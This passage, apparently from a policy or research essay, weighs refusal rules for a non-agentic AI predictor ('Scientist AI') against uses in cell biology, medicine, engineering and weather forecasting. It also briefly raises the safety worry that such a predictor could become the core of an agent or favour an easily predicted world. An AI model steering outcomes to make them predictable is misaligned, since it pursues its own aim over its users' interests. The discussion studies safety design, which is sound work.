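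A more awkward problem is that the compromise moves the choice from the person to the machine. In the farmer's planning loop, the predictor supplied numbers and a person compared them. Here the system compares the actions itself and reports the best one. The system is then pursuing an aim, even if only to gain knowledge. *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) shows that the expected information gain equals the expected improvement in the experimenter's forecast under a logarithmic scoring rule. That revives the worry of Hubinger and colleagues about systems that favour an easily predicted world. Refusing to release predictions was supposed to keep the system from serving as the core of an agent, but for experiments it would have the system do more of an agent's work.

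### When the prediction is the product

The compromise assumes that scientists want the experiment and can do without the prediction, but in some fields they want the prediction itself.

In one such field, biologists turn a gene's activity up or down, or add a drug, and study how cells respond. They call these interventions perturbations and measure the response as changes in the activity of thousands of other genes. They would like to predict the response without doing the experiment, since there are far too many combinations of genes, drugs and cell types to test. This is a clear case of predicting P(Y | do(X)), and confounding is a serious problem. Two genes may be active in the same cells because a third gene controls both, in which case turning one off does nothing to the other.

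A predictor that refused to make these predictions would lose little usefulness if the predictions were poor, and in 2025 there was good reason to think they were. Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, tested seven deep-learning models, including five large models that other groups had trained on data from many single cells. One test used measurements of 19,264 genes in a line of cancer cells after researchers had increased the activity of 100 genes individually and 124 pairs of genes. The models trained on the results for all the single genes and half of the pairs, then predicted the results for the other pairs. All seven had substantially larger errors than a simple baseline that added the separate effects of the two genes.

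The models did no better with genes not perturbed in the training data. None consistently beat predicting the average of the training results for every gene. *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms* (Wong, Hill and Moccia, 2025) and *Systema* (2025), which covered ten datasets, also found that simple methods matched or beat established deep-learning models.

Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues also compared kinds of training data. Training on large collections of ordinary single-cell data was only slightly better than using random numbers, while a simple linear model trained on perturbations in a different cell line consistently beat everything else. All four datasets came from cancer cells, so the result may not generalize. Still, it is what one would expect if observing cells is a poor substitute for intervening in them, and it suggests that a predictor limited to associational answers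 would be of little use for choosing experiments.

Other researchers criticized the tests. *Deep Learning-Based Genetic Perturbation Models Do Outperform Uninformative Baselines on Well-Calibrated Metrics* (2025) argues that the models' poor results came largely from how they were scored. *Where Simple Baselines Fail* (2026) calls the debate ill-posed because the usual tests mix easy cases with hard ones. Across nine datasets, simple methods had nearly solved about 40% of the cases, which left little room for a better model to do better.

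Newer results make the case for the models much stronger. *Predicting Transcriptional Responses to Diverse Perturbations with CellGemma* (Wang, Mahmoudieh et al., December 1, 2026) presents a language model trained on more than 564 million single-cell profiles and then on 15,905 perturbations in 235 cell lines. The model learns how each response differs from the average response, so it can't score well by just repeating the average. Across 32 test settings, it recovered 49% of the recoverable signal, compared with 33% for predicting the average response and 31% for the best earlier model of similar breadth.

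The best predictions still depend heavily on earlier experiments. In Arc Institute's *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge* (2026), a public competition, entrants had to predict the effect of turning down particular genes in cell lines for which their models' training included no perturbation data. According to *Arc虚拟细胞大赛出结果了，前七名都用真实实验找答案* (2026), from the Chinese news site 网易 (NetEase), researchers had already turned down 277 of the 300 test genes in one well-studied cell line and published the results. The leading teams started from such experiments and adjusted them to the new cells. The sequencing company Illumina won using its own huge collection of perturbation data, but two independent researchers came second using 222 datasets they had compiled from published work. *VCBench* (2026) found a similar dependence in nine models, which all did better on combinations of genes when their training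 had included more of the individual genes.

Those earlier results are facts about the past, so the own-action rule would let a biologist ask for them. The biologist would then have to work out what they imply for the new cells, which is the difficult part and the one people build these models to do.

Wang and colleagues also used CellGemma to look for a way to treat thyroid cancer. CAR T cells are immune cells that researchers engineer to attack any cell carrying a chosen protein, and they work badly on tumours that carry too little of it. The team wanted to raise the amount of one such protein, GPNMB, on the cancer cells. They used the model to predict the effects of 15,000 compounds and of reducing the activity of each gene in the genome, then tested promising candidates in the laboratory. Some compounds the model had never encountered raised GPNMB and helped the CAR T cells kill the cancer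 cells, although the effects varied between cell lines.

The recommended experiments here are the compounds that the model expects to raise GPNMB most, so the compromise of releasing the list without the predictions still gives the operator a ranking of actions by how well they are expected to achieve a goal. If the system ranked the compounds by information gain instead, it would favour those whose effects would reveal most about the cell, which might not raise GPNMB at all. If it refused to give any list, the team would have 15,000 compounds and no indication of where to start.

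## Medicine and engineering: predictions that mislead when the action is left out

A biologist who can't get a forecast from a predictor has to run more experiments, but a doctor may be worse off. The own-action rule blocks "What will happen if I send this patient home?" but allows "How likely is this patient to die?", and an accurate answer to the second question can lead the doctor to choose the wrong treatment.

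### Pneumonia and asthma

In the mid-1990s a project based in Pittsburgh tried to work out which pneumonia patients doctors could safely treat at home. *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005) reports that hospital care cost 18 to 28 times as much as home care on average. The plan was to predict each patient's probability of death, admit those at high risk and treat the rest at home.

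Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997), in *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, used the records of 14,199 adults from 78 American hospitals. Each record contained 46 findings, such as age, heart rate and whether the patient had asthma, and showed whether the patient died in hospital. About 11% of the patients did. The team trained eight kinds of model on 9,847 patients and tested them on the other 4,352. Among the roughly 30% of test patients that each model rated most likely to survive, fewer than 1.5% died.

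One of the eight methods learned rules that people could read. *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) describes a set of rules that labelled 1,521 of the test patients as low risk. Fifteen of them died, which met the project doctors' target death rate of 1%.

On one of the project's datasets, the method also learned that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains that the pattern was real, because hospitals usually put patients with asthma straight into intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than the others. Without hospital care, their risk would have been much higher.

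Suppose 5% of pneumonia patients with asthma die after intensive care, but 25% would die if treated at home (both figures are made up). A model trained on hospital records correctly predicts a 5% risk. If doctors conclude that these patients are safe to treat at home and send 1,000 of them home, about 250 will die instead of 50. The doctors needed P(death | asthma, do(treat at home)), but the model estimated P(death | asthma).

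The team could read the rule and saw that it was dangerous, so nobody acted on it. The project's most accurate models were neural networks, which had presumably learned the same rule, but nobody could read them to find out what else they had learned. For example, pregnant women may also have received more intensive care, which would have made them look safer in the data than they were. So the team chose logistic regression, a simpler method whose weights people can inspect and correct.

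Neither of the project's two papers from the 1990s mentions the asthma rule, so the story depends on the later account. But Caruana had worked on the original project, and in 2015 Caruana and colleagues trained a new model on the 14,199 records that showed the same pattern. The model also predicted a lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, possibly for similar reasons. The explanation about intensive care is less well documented than the pattern, because Caruana and colleagues give no figures for how many patients with asthma went there.

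They suggest repairing the model by deleting the effect of asthma or by having an expert redraw it so that asthma raises the risk. The expert must then supply an interventional prediction from general medical knowledge, because the records contain only hospital patients. Cooper and colleagues had stated openly in 1997 that they assumed a patient with a very low risk of death in hospital would also have a very low risk at home. They explained that the ideal test, assigning patients to home or hospital at random, would be unethical because some severely ill people would end up at home.

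A doctor using a predictor under the own-action rule would be in much the same position as someone using the unrepaired model. The scaffold would return "no prediction" for treatment at home but release a 5% risk of death for the patient. The no-influence rule would also release 5%, since doctors who hadn't seen the answer would still use intensive care. Unlike the council's forecast for its bridge, the 5% forecast gives no warning, because usual care already includes intensive care.

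The doctor could still ask where hospitals had treated such patients in the past. The answer would show that the 5% depended on intensive care. A careful doctor would then ignore that figure but still would not know the risk at home.

### What "a patient's risk" can mean

Caruana (2022) calls the unrepaired pneumonia model correct for an insurer, who wants to know how many patients will die given the care they actually get. The model needs repair only if doctors will use it to choose that care.

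van Geloven, Swanson and colleagues (2020), in *Prediction meets causal inference*, distinguish four things that a doctor might mean by a patient's risk. They illustrate them with 2,045 Dutch patients who had started dialysis, 749 of whom later received a kidney transplant. The estimates below are for a 50-year-old starting haemodialysis, over ten years. The last column adds what a doctor who could arrange a transplant would get under the own-action rule.

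| Question | Estimate | Own-action rule |
|---|---|---|
| How likely is death if nobody gets a transplant? | 59–62% | Refuse, if withholding a transplant counts as an action |
| How likely is death if transplants go on as in recent years? | 43% | Answer |
| How likely is death before a transplant? | 34% | Answer |
| How likely is either death or a transplant? | 95% | Answer |

The model uses only age and type of dialysis, so it is an illustration and not a guide to treatment. But the answers range from 34% to 95% for the same patient, and van Geloven and colleagues say that only the first kind of estimate can inform the decision to start treatment. The others assume that doctors will go on treating the same kinds of patient as before, and they become wrong if doctors use them to treat different ones. The own-action rule would therefore withhold the one figure in the table that helps with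 the decision. (The doctor would also need the risk with a transplant, which the rule would withhold as well.)

The same ambiguity affects QRISK, which British doctors use every day to decide whether to offer a statin. It estimates a person's ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease. The threshold for offering a statin is 10%, according to *Making predictions under interventions*, a case study from New Zealand. The developers of QRISK3 followed people who were not taking statins at the start, but ignored whether they began later. Its estimates therefore describe a population in which some people start taking statins.

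Suppose someone's risk without a statin is 11%. If half of all similar people start taking one, and it cuts their risk by a quarter, the group's average risk is about 9.6% (these figures are also made up). A doctor who mistakes this average for the risk without treatment won't offer the statin, although the person's untreated risk is above the threshold. Sperrin, Diaz-Ordaz and Pajouheshnia (2021), in *Treatment Drop-in*, point out that offering treatment to people with high scores implicitly assumes that the scores show untreated risk.

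Doctors who can't get the prediction they need may improvise. *Making predictions under interventions* describes people giving a prediction model the characteristics they expect a patient to have after treatment, such as a lower blood pressure, and reading off the new score. The paper suggests that this practice is widespread but unlikely to give accurate estimates, since the model's developers didn't design it to predict the effects of treatment.

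Researchers have developed models that predict what would happen if a given action were taken. This is called prediction under intervention, and Lin, Sperrin and colleagues (2021) say in *A scoping review of causal methods enabling predictions under hypothetical interventions* that decision-support tools often need it. More data alone won't turn an ordinary model into one of these. *From algorithms to action* argues that larger datasets and more flexible algorithms do not close the gap between accuracy and usefulness, because that gap is causal.

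A predictor that is allowed to answer would also need the right data. To estimate untreated risk from ordinary records, researchers need to have measured whatever influenced both the treatment and the outcome, and they need some untreated patients of each kind. The 1990s pneumonia records included no patients treated at home, with or without asthma, so a predictor would have to get the answer from other data or from theories of how the disease works, as the designers of Scientist AI intend.

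### Accurate after deployment, and still harmful

Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, prove that a hospital can fail to notice a misleading model even if it checks the model's predictions once doctors are using it. In their main example, a cancer centre gives radiotherapy to all its patients near the end of life. To spare some of them the side effects, it decides to treat only those who a model predicts will live longest. Patients with fast-growing tumours tend to die sooner, so the centre stops treating them. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so these are the patients it would have helped.

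In a made-up example, half the patients have slow-growing tumours, and 60% of them survive six months with or without radiotherapy. Of those with fast-growing tumours, 40% survive six months with radiotherapy and 20% without it. The centre treats anyone whose predicted chance of surviving six months is above 50%.

| | Before the model | After the model |
|---|---|---|
| Survival, slow-growing tumours | 60% | 60% |
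| Survival, fast-growing tumours | 40% | 20% |
| Survival, all patients | 50% | 40% |
| AUC | 0.60 | 0.71 |

AUC is a standard measure of how well a model ranks patients by risk, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Using a harmful model can raise its AUC, because the patients predicted to do badly now do even worse. In simulations, van Amsterdam and colleagues found that harmful models could raise the AUC by more than 0.1, even without extreme treatment effects. Conversely, if doctors use a model to find high-risk patients and then save them, its predictions look worse, and a hospital might withdraw it even though it was saving lives.

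Besides ranking patients correctly, an accurate model should be calibrated, meaning that about 40% of the patients given a 40% chance of survival should survive. The radiotherapy model is not calibrated after deployment, because only 20% of the patients with fast-growing tumours now survive. But van Amsterdam and colleagues show that, in the setting they study, a model that is calibrated both before and after deployment can't have improved anyone's treatment. Either doctors are treating the same patients as before, or they have changed treatment only where it makes no difference.

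Retraining can hide the damage. If the centre trains a new model on its latest records, the model will predict 20% for fast-growing tumours. That prediction is now correct, and it keeps those patients below the threshold.

Bengio and colleagues require an answer to remain correct after its release, and this condition has the same weakness here. It would help in the asthma case, since the 5% figure would stop being correct once doctors began sending patients home because of it. For a fast-growing tumour, though, the only answer that stays correct is 20%. If the answer is 50% or less, doctors withhold radiotherapy and 20% of patients survive, and if it is higher, doctors give radiotherapy and 40% survive. So an honest predictor that met the condition would answer 20%, and these patients would not get radiotherapy.

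Zezulka and Genin (2025), in *Prediction, Performativity, and Potential Outcomes*, object in general to choosing predictions because they will come true. They consider self-fulfilling predictions of high risk more insidious than the asthma case, where unexpected deaths would at least alert the hospital. They propose predicting what would happen under each option. The centre would then know that radiotherapy raises six-month survival from 20% to 40% for one group, while survival for the other is 60% with or without it. People could use these four numbers whether they care most about side effects or survival, but the own-action rule would withhold all of them.

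Seyedsalehi, Scola and Fazel (2025), in *Precision psychiatry*, reject the claim that models which don't predict causal effects are futile at best and harmful at worst. They note that such models aim to estimate the probability of an outcome, not the effect of changing something. That is fair, and a hospital that uses a forecast of deaths only to plan its staffing will not make the radiotherapy mistake. The harm arises when a doctor uses the forecast to choose a treatment, which is more likely if the system won't provide anything better.

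### Trials, guidelines and doses

Some medical decisions depend on these predictions much more than others. Suppose researchers want to test a new drug that might stop kidney stones from coming back. To decide how many patients to recruit, they have to predict how often stones will return with and without the drug. If they expect a fall from 20% to 10%, they need about 200 patients in each group. If they expect a fall only to 15%, they need about 900. (Both figures use the common standards of a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect.)

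Earlier trials may supply the 20%. The figure for the new drug is an own-action prediction, and if the drug is really new, nobody has published that figure. Without a predictor, researchers would estimate it from similar drugs or run a small trial first, as they do now. They would lose some time and might recruit too few or too many patients, but the trial could still go ahead. After the trial ends, the own-action rule lets anyone ask about its result.

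A committee writing a treatment guideline can rely largely on such results. It decides what doctors should offer a type of patient, such as adults who have had two kidney stones, so it doesn't need a prediction for each person. If trials show that a drug halves the risk, it will prevent about 20 recurrences per 100 people whose untreated risk is 40%, but only two per 100 people whose untreated risk is 4%. The committee can weigh those numbers against the side effects and the cost. It has less evidence when no trial exists, and no ethical trial could have shown how patients with severe pneumonia would fare with home care.

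Choosing a dose from published results is harder. For many drugs, the average level in the blood is the rate of dosing divided by the clearance, which is the volume of blood the body clears of the drug each hour. Suppose a doctor wants a level of 10 milligrams per litre. A patient who clears two litres an hour needs 20 milligrams an hour, or 480 a day. The same dose would give someone who clears one litre an hour twice the intended level.

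Published tables list doses by weight and kidney function, so they cover most patients. They are less help with an 85-year-old who has failing kidneys and takes six other drugs, because trials may have included nobody like that. The doctor would want to ask the predictor to compare several doses for this patient, then take a blood sample and ask again, which is the planning loop with a blood level as the goal. Without the predictions, the doctor can start with a low dose and adjust it after each blood test. That works for many drugs, but it leaves the patient undertreated for a while, and it doesn't help with a drug that someone takes only once.

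### The strength of a beam that nobody has built

In engineering, it can be impossible to leave the action out of the question. Suppose an engineer is designing a small footbridge from a timber beam that rests on a support at each end. The beam must carry a load P at its middle. If the supports are a distance L apart and the beam has width b and depth h, the greatest bending stress is

stress = 3PL / (2bh²).

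An engineer is checking whether a timber beam can carry a load of 10,000 newtons, about the weight of one tonne. The beam spans 4,000 millimetres and is 100 millimetres wide and 200 deep. Ignoring the beam's own weight, the stress is 15 newtons per square millimetre. If the safe limit for this timber is 12, the beam is too weak. The engineer tries a depth of 250 millimetres, gets a stress of 9.6 and accepts the design.

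As with the 40-tonne bridge, the engineer is asking what would happen if someone applied the load. But here someone has to make the beam first, so the engineer wants P(holds | do(depth = 250), do(load = 10,000)). Trying one depth after another until the beam passes is a small planning loop.

The own-action rule would at least let the engineer ask whether an existing bridge will survive next winter's usual traffic, but a bridge that is still a drawing has no usual traffic to base a forecast on. If the rule exempted questions about the strength of new designs, the engineer could compare as many designs as they liked.

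Relying on records of existing bridges instead could be as misleading as relying on the pneumonia data. Engineers put deeper beams where they expect heavier lorries, so bridges with deep beams may crack at least as often as bridges with shallow ones. Someone reading an accurate summary of those records could decide to save money by using a shallow beam on a busy road.

### A controller that predicts before every command

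Some machines run the planning loop without a person. In model predictive control, a standard engineering method, a controller predicts what each possible sequence of commands would do over the next few steps. It carries out the first command of the best sequence that stays within the safety limits, measures the result and starts again.

Take a charger that has to fill a battery as quickly as possible without letting it go above 45°C. Each minute it can supply 0, 10, 15 or 20 amps. The battery is at 40°C in a room at 20°C. In this simplified example, the temperature changes each minute by

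0.02 × current² − 0.1 × (battery temperature − room temperature).

At 20 amps the battery would gain 8 degrees and lose 2 in the first minute, reaching 46°C, which is too hot. At 15 amps it would reach 42.5°C after one minute, 44.75°C after two and about 46.8°C after three. A controller that predicted only one minute ahead would miss the overheating at 15 amps. One that predicts three minutes ahead compares 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 sequences and finds that 15, 15 and then 10 amps would keep the battery just below 45°C. It supplies 15 amps for a minute, measures the temperature and compares another 64 sequences. In an hour it makes 3,840 predictions, and each one answers an own-action query.

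A forecast that left out the command would be useless here, and possibly dangerous. In logs from a working charger, the battery would almost never overheat, and it would usually be coolest when the current was high. Both patterns exist because the controller uses high currents only when the battery is cool. Someone who concluded that high currents were safe, and replaced the controller with a constant 20 amp current, would make the same mistake as a doctor who sent home a patient with asthma because such patients rarely die.

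### Leaving the answers to specialised simulators

Engineers already have programs that calculate stresses and battery temperatures, and pharmacologists have models of how the body clears particular drugs. A general predictor could therefore refuse questions about the consequences of its users' actions and leave them to these simulators. One advantage is that a program that only calculates stresses in beams can help someone plan very little besides a beam. Engineers can also inspect its equations and test them against real beams.

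This division of labour would make almost no difference for the charger. It needs thousands of quick predictions an hour, so its designers would probably use a small dedicated model even if a general predictor were allowed to answer its questions. Much the same is true of an ordinary beam, because the formula has been in textbooks for generations.

The loss is much greater where nobody has reliable equations. No established formula predicts how a particular patient with asthma and pneumonia would do at home. Building a simulator for that would mean solving the problem that doctors wanted the general predictor to solve. It might be possible with enough data, as CellGemma suggests for cells. But a specialised simulator is still a planning tool within its own field, as the search for compounds to raise GPNMB showed.

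That limit may be worth having. Many plans that would worry AI safety researchers depend on how people, companies and governments would react, and no simulator models all of those reactions as well as a strong general predictor might. Refusal would limit planning to fields where someone had already built a good model.

But ordinary decisions cross fields too. The program that passed the 250-millimetre beam doesn't account for the preservative the builder will put on the timber, which corrodes the steel bolts, and a program for timber preservatives may not include bolts. A general predictor could identify the problem if the engineer could ask what would happen to the finished bridge. With separate simulators, people have to notice it themselves, and they may not find out until the bolts fail.

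Simulators also lack some of the protections planned for the general predictor. A simple simulator computes the result of one set of equations, even where those equations no longer apply, and doesn't weigh competing theories. It also has no guardrail. This hardly matters when it only simulates beams, but it would matter for a simulator with a wider scope, because operators who moved their questions to it would lose the general predictor's check for harm.

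## What a predictor could still offer science without these answers

Many decisions don't require predicting what an action will do. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2015), in *Prediction Policy Problems*, compare two policymakers. One faces a drought and must decide whether to pay for a rain dance. The other sees clouds and must decide whether to take an umbrella to work. The dance is worth paying for only if it causes rain, but the umbrella has no effect on the rain, so the second policymaker needs only a forecast.

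They express the difference with a derivative. Let X₀ be the action, Y the outcome (here, rain) and π the payoff, which depends on both. The benefit of doing slightly more of X₀ is

dπ/dX₀ = ∂π/∂X₀ + (∂π/∂Y) × (∂Y/∂X₀).

The term ∂π/∂X₀ is the direct benefit of the action, such as staying dry. This benefit depends on how much rain falls, so calculating it requires a prediction of Y. The product after it is the benefit that comes from changing Y, and calculating that requires ∂Y/∂X₀, the causal effect of the action on the outcome. For an umbrella, ∂Y/∂X₀ is zero because carrying one doesn't affect the rain, while for a rain dance ∂π/∂X₀ is zero because dancing brings no direct benefit.

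When the asker's action doesn't affect the outcome (∂Y/∂X₀ = 0), the own-action rule doesn't deprive the asker of any information. The scaffold would refuse "Will it rain if I take my umbrella?", but the asker can get the same answer by asking "Will it rain?"

Most decisions lie somewhere in between. Watering maize costs money directly and also changes the yield. But a farmer can ask the predictor only how much rain to expect over the next ten days, and rely on experience for what water does to maize. This is the best case for combining refusal with usefulness, because the predictor describes the conditions people will act in, and people work out the effects of their actions themselves. It requires them to know the payoffs already, as Kleinberg and colleagues assume.

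### Which operations come too late

The main example is surgery to replace a worn hip or knee. About 500,000 people a year have this operation through Medicare, the American public health insurance programme for older people. It costs about $15,000 and recovery takes months, so it does little for someone who will die soon afterwards. Doctors know roughly how much a new joint helps patients who survive, but they don't know which patients will survive.

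Kleinberg and colleagues studied 98,090 people who had the operation in 2010. In the first month 1.4% died, some perhaps because of the surgery, and another 4.2% died over the rest of the year. The team predicted only the later deaths, to keep the effects of the surgery itself out of the forecast. They trained a model on 65,395 of the patients, using 3,305 variables from earlier insurance claims, and tested it on the rest. Among the tenth of test patients with the highest predicted risk, 24% died in that period, nearly six times the average. (For the riskiest 1%, the paper gives a death rate of 56% in the text but 43.5% in the table.)

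They then simulated giving the riskiest tenth of operations to other eligible people whose predicted risk was no higher than average for that group. Across Medicare, this would avoid 10,512 futile operations a year and free $158 million for patients who would benefit. It would also postpone surgery for 38,533 people who would have lived, nearly four for every futile operation avoided.

Under the own-action rule, a surgeon could still ask how likely a patient is to live another year. That prediction is most of what this method needs, but ranking patients by risk alone also assumes that those who survive benefit about equally. Kleinberg and colleagues checked this indirectly and found that riskier patients had used physiotherapy, joint injections and doctor's visits for joint pain about as much as the others had. This is fairly weak evidence of how much a new hip would help them, but asking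 the predictor directly would be an own-action query.

The records also cover only people whom surgeons agreed to operate on. If surgeons turned down some other eligible people because they looked frail, and the frailty didn't show up in insurance claims, the model would underestimate the risk for those people. The pneumonia model underestimated the danger of asthma for patients treated at home for a similar reason.

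### Forecasting the weather

Weather forecasting is a purer umbrella problem, and AI systems now do it very well. In February 2025 the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) began running its Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System, AIFS, alongside its physics-based model. AIFS uses about a thousandth as much energy per forecast as the older model (ECMWF, 2025). ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback* reports that AIFS has errors 5 to 15% lower for most variables up to 15 days ahead. For rain, the improvement gives up to one extra day of warning. AIFS is also much better at predicting the paths of tropical cyclones, though it tends to underestimate their strength, and its resolution is coarser, at 31 kilometres against 9 for the physics-based model.

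ECMWF upgraded both systems in May 2026. Clare, Hahner and colleagues report in *Implementation of AIFS v2* that the new AIFS predicts wave heights with errors about 10% lower than those of the upgraded physics-based model. AIFS starts each forecast from the physics-based system's estimate of the current weather, and they also report that the old AIFS's errors in air temperature rose by up to 20% when ECMWF changed how it makes that estimate. The developers had to train the new version on examples of the changed estimates. Predictions based on past patterns can fail when the source of the data changes, even if nobody is trying to influence the outcome. In November 2026, ECMWF's *From observations to forecasts* announced real-time AI forecasts made directly from observations, without such an estimate.

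Forecasts of this kind contain no advice, but people change their plans because of them. In *The value of forecasts*, Burlig, Jina and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 250 Indian villages to receive an early forecast of when the monsoon would begin, insurance, or neither. Farmers who received the forecast changed how much land they cultivated, which crops they grew and how much they spent on inputs such as seed and fertilizer.

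In 2025 the Indian government sent monsoon forecasts to about 38 million farmers in 13 states. India's Press Information Bureau reports that 31–52% of the farmers surveyed adjusted their sowing or land preparation in response. (A survey can't establish what they would have done without the forecast, which is why the trial in the 250 villages matters.)

Aitken, Masiwal and colleagues produced the 2025 forecasts by combining AIFS and a Google model with a statistical model based on 124 years of rainfall records (*Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making*, 2026). Farmers need to know when continuous rain will start, because crops sown after an early shower may die in the dry spell that follows. In 2025, the monsoon reached the Indian mainland eight days early, then stopped advancing for more than two weeks. The forecasts scored about 20% better than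 forecasts based only on past starting dates.

The team sent farmers probabilities and left the decision to them. Suppose, using made-up figures, that rain has just fallen and there is a 30% chance of a dry spell. A farmer who sows now would lose 40,000 rupees in a dry spell, and one who waits would lose 10,000 if the rain continues. The expected loss is 0.3 × 40,000 = 12,000 rupees from sowing and 0.7 × 10,000 = 7,000 from waiting, so this farmer should wait. A neighbour with some irrigation would lose only 20,000 in a dry spell. The neighbour's expected loss from sowing is 6,000, so the neighbour should sow, and advising everyone to wait would have been wrong.

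Aitken and colleagues prove more generally that if the probabilities are calibrated, each farmer does at least as well on average with them as with a simpler message derived from them. For a text message to millions of people, leaving out the action therefore makes the forecast more useful. The argument is weaker for a predictor like Scientist AI, because a farmer could describe the farm in the query and ask which choice is better. Both farmers in the example also already knew what they stood to lose, whereas a farmer trying an unfamiliar crop might not.

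### Three kinds of scientific task

*Data science is science's second chance to get causal inference right* (Hernán, Hsu and Healy, 2018) divides what scientists do with data into three tasks. Description summarizes features of the world, for example by sorting women who have had a stroke into groups with similar characteristics. Prediction uses some features to estimate others, such as a woman's risk of having a stroke next year. Counterfactual prediction, which includes interventional prediction, estimates what would happen if the world were different, such as whether starting a statin would reduce her risk of stroke.

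The table applies this classification and the two refusal rules based on actions and interventions to questions from several fields. The behaviour, no-influence and harm rules would normally allow all of these questions.

| Question | Task | Own-action rule | Interventional rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| How likely is a large earthquake here in the next 30 years? | Prediction | Answer | Answer |
| Which elements does this star contain? | Prediction | Answer | Answer |
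| Does this scan show a kidney stone? | Prediction | Answer | Answer |
| Which of these patients resemble each other? | Description | Answer | Answer |
| Is this theorem true? | None of the three | Answer | Answer |
| What shape does this natural protein have? | Prediction | Answer | Answer |
| When would this liquid, which nobody has made, freeze? | Counterfactual prediction | Depends on the reading | Refuse |
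| Why did the bolts in this footbridge fail? | Counterfactual prediction | Answer | Refuse |

Astronomers would lose very little under either rule, since they can't act on the stars. Mathematicians would lose nothing, because a proof is valid whatever anyone does with it. An earthquake forecast would still have practical value because engineers already know how to strengthen buildings. Diagnosis is similar when a good treatment guideline exists. If the predictor identifies a kidney stone, doctors already know from published trials how to treat it.

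Hernán and colleagues argue that a predictive algorithm can show that someone needs to make a decision but can't help them make it. For example, an algorithm that identifies patients with severe heart failure provides no information about whether a transplant is their best option. This seems too strong as a general claim, since a forecast of rain does help someone decide whether to take an umbrella. But that person already knows what an umbrella does, while doctors often don't know what a transplant will do for a particular patient. A transplant, unlike an umbrella, is also meant to change the outcome being predicted.

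People can check ordinary predictions against what happens, and Hernán and colleagues have their students compete to build the most accurate predictive model. They can't hold the same competition for causal estimates from observational data, because the data don't show which estimate is closest to the truth. With the farmer's three watering schedules, the harvest provides evidence about the schedule the farmer used, but none about how the same field would have done under the other two. This counts in favour of refusal, because people could check more of the answers from a predictor limited to forecasts and descriptions, and use its record to decide whether to trust it.

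### Descriptions that guide design

A protein is a chain of smaller molecules that folds into a shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. A predictor that can predict the shape of a protein found in maize may also be able to predict the shape of a chain that nobody has made. The first task seems as descriptive as identifying the elements in a star, but the second lets a designer who wants a particular shape ask about thousands of chains and make the one whose predicted shape comes closest.

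Suppose a company needs a battery electrolyte (the liquid that carries charge inside a battery) that won't freeze at −40°C. A program lists 10,000 possible molecules, asks the predictor for each one's freezing point and sorts the answers. None of the queries mentions an action, the company or a battery. This is still the planning loop, but the program ranks things the company could make by their properties instead of actions by their consequences.

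A liquid's freezing point doesn't depend on why someone made it, so there is no confounding, and the associational and interventional predictions are the same. Hernán and colleagues note that the distinction is unnecessary for decisions about systems whose rules people can write into an algorithm, such as the game of Go or the motion of a car. They don't discuss molecules, but similar reasoning seems to apply. The predictor could still be wrong about unusual molecules if it had learned mainly from ordinary ones.

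Under the own-action rule, the company gets all 10,000 answers unless the designers treat questions about physical properties as questions about actions. Under the interventional rule, the system would refuse questions about molecules nobody has made, as it would refuse questions about new bridge designs. Under the harm rule, the system could help design an electrolyte but refuse to help design something dangerous.

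The company's loop works only as far as the company can express its goal as a property of an object. A freezing point is such a property, but whether a car battery containing the liquid will last ten winters depends on how people build, charge and drive the car, so the company would have to test that. A rule that allowed questions about properties would therefore restrict a materials chemist much less than a doctor or a minister, whose goals usually concern what happens to people. The rule could still be risky, because some of the most dangerous things people could make are objects with useful properties.

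### Explaining what has already happened

A causal explanation of a past event usually implies something about what would have happened without the cause. If an investigator concludes that the bolts in a footbridge failed because the timber preservative corroded them, this implies that the bolts would probably have lasted with a different preservative. The investigator is estimating the probability that the bolts would have survived with the other preservative, given that the builder used this one and the bolts failed.

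Under the interventional rule, the scaffold would refuse to give that probability. It would also have to refuse to explain events that nobody could have influenced, such as the dinosaurs' extinction or a star's explosion, because those explanations rest on the same kind of comparison. It would be strange for a scientific predictor to forecast eclipses but be unable to explain extinctions, and this seems a strong reason to reject the interventional rule.

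The own-action rule allows these explanations, so historians, geologists and accident investigators could keep using the predictor much as before. People can use the answers in later decisions, as with the farmer's question about planting earlier. For example, whoever builds the next footbridge can choose a different preservative.

These answers are also among the hardest to check, because nobody can observe the bridge the builder didn't build. Laboratory tests of bolts in each preservative would help, but many historical events can't be tested this way.

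### How much research is left

If the designers adopt the own-action rule and read it narrowly, the predictor could still answer questions about properties and past causes. It could classify observations, estimate how well competing theories explain existing data, check proofs and forecast events that the asker can't affect. After scientists ran an experiment, it could estimate how strongly the result supported each theory, but they would have to choose the experiment without asking the predictor what the results were likely to be.

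This may be closer to what the designers now intend than their earlier work suggests. In 2026 Fornasiere and colleagues wrote that when two theories fit all past observations equally well, Scientist AI would average over both and would have no drive to seek an experiment that could separate them. They add that users would have no channel for giving it such a drive. The emphasis was different in the 2025 design, in which a network proposed informative experiments.

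Researchers who mainly want to understand things would lose the least. A seismologist or an astronomer might hardly notice the rule. Doctors could still use the predictor for diagnosis, but not to choose treatments for unusual patients. Cell biologists would lose the predictions they most want. They could still learn a great deal about the cell, but much of the practical point of that knowledge is to decide what to do to the cell.

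The case that a predictor can refuse these questions and stay useful is therefore strongest in fields where people can't change what they are studying, or already know what their own actions will do. These fields make up a large part of science, including some of the work with the most immediate public benefit. They don't include research that aims to find new ways of changing things.

### Forecasts for an ill-intentioned operator

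An umbrella forecast is equally useful to people with bad aims. Suppose a seed trader asks which districts will have early rain followed by a dry spell. Farmers there may lose their first crop and have to sow again, so the trader buys up the local seed in advance and resells it to them at three times the price. The own-action rule allows the question because it concerns only the weather.

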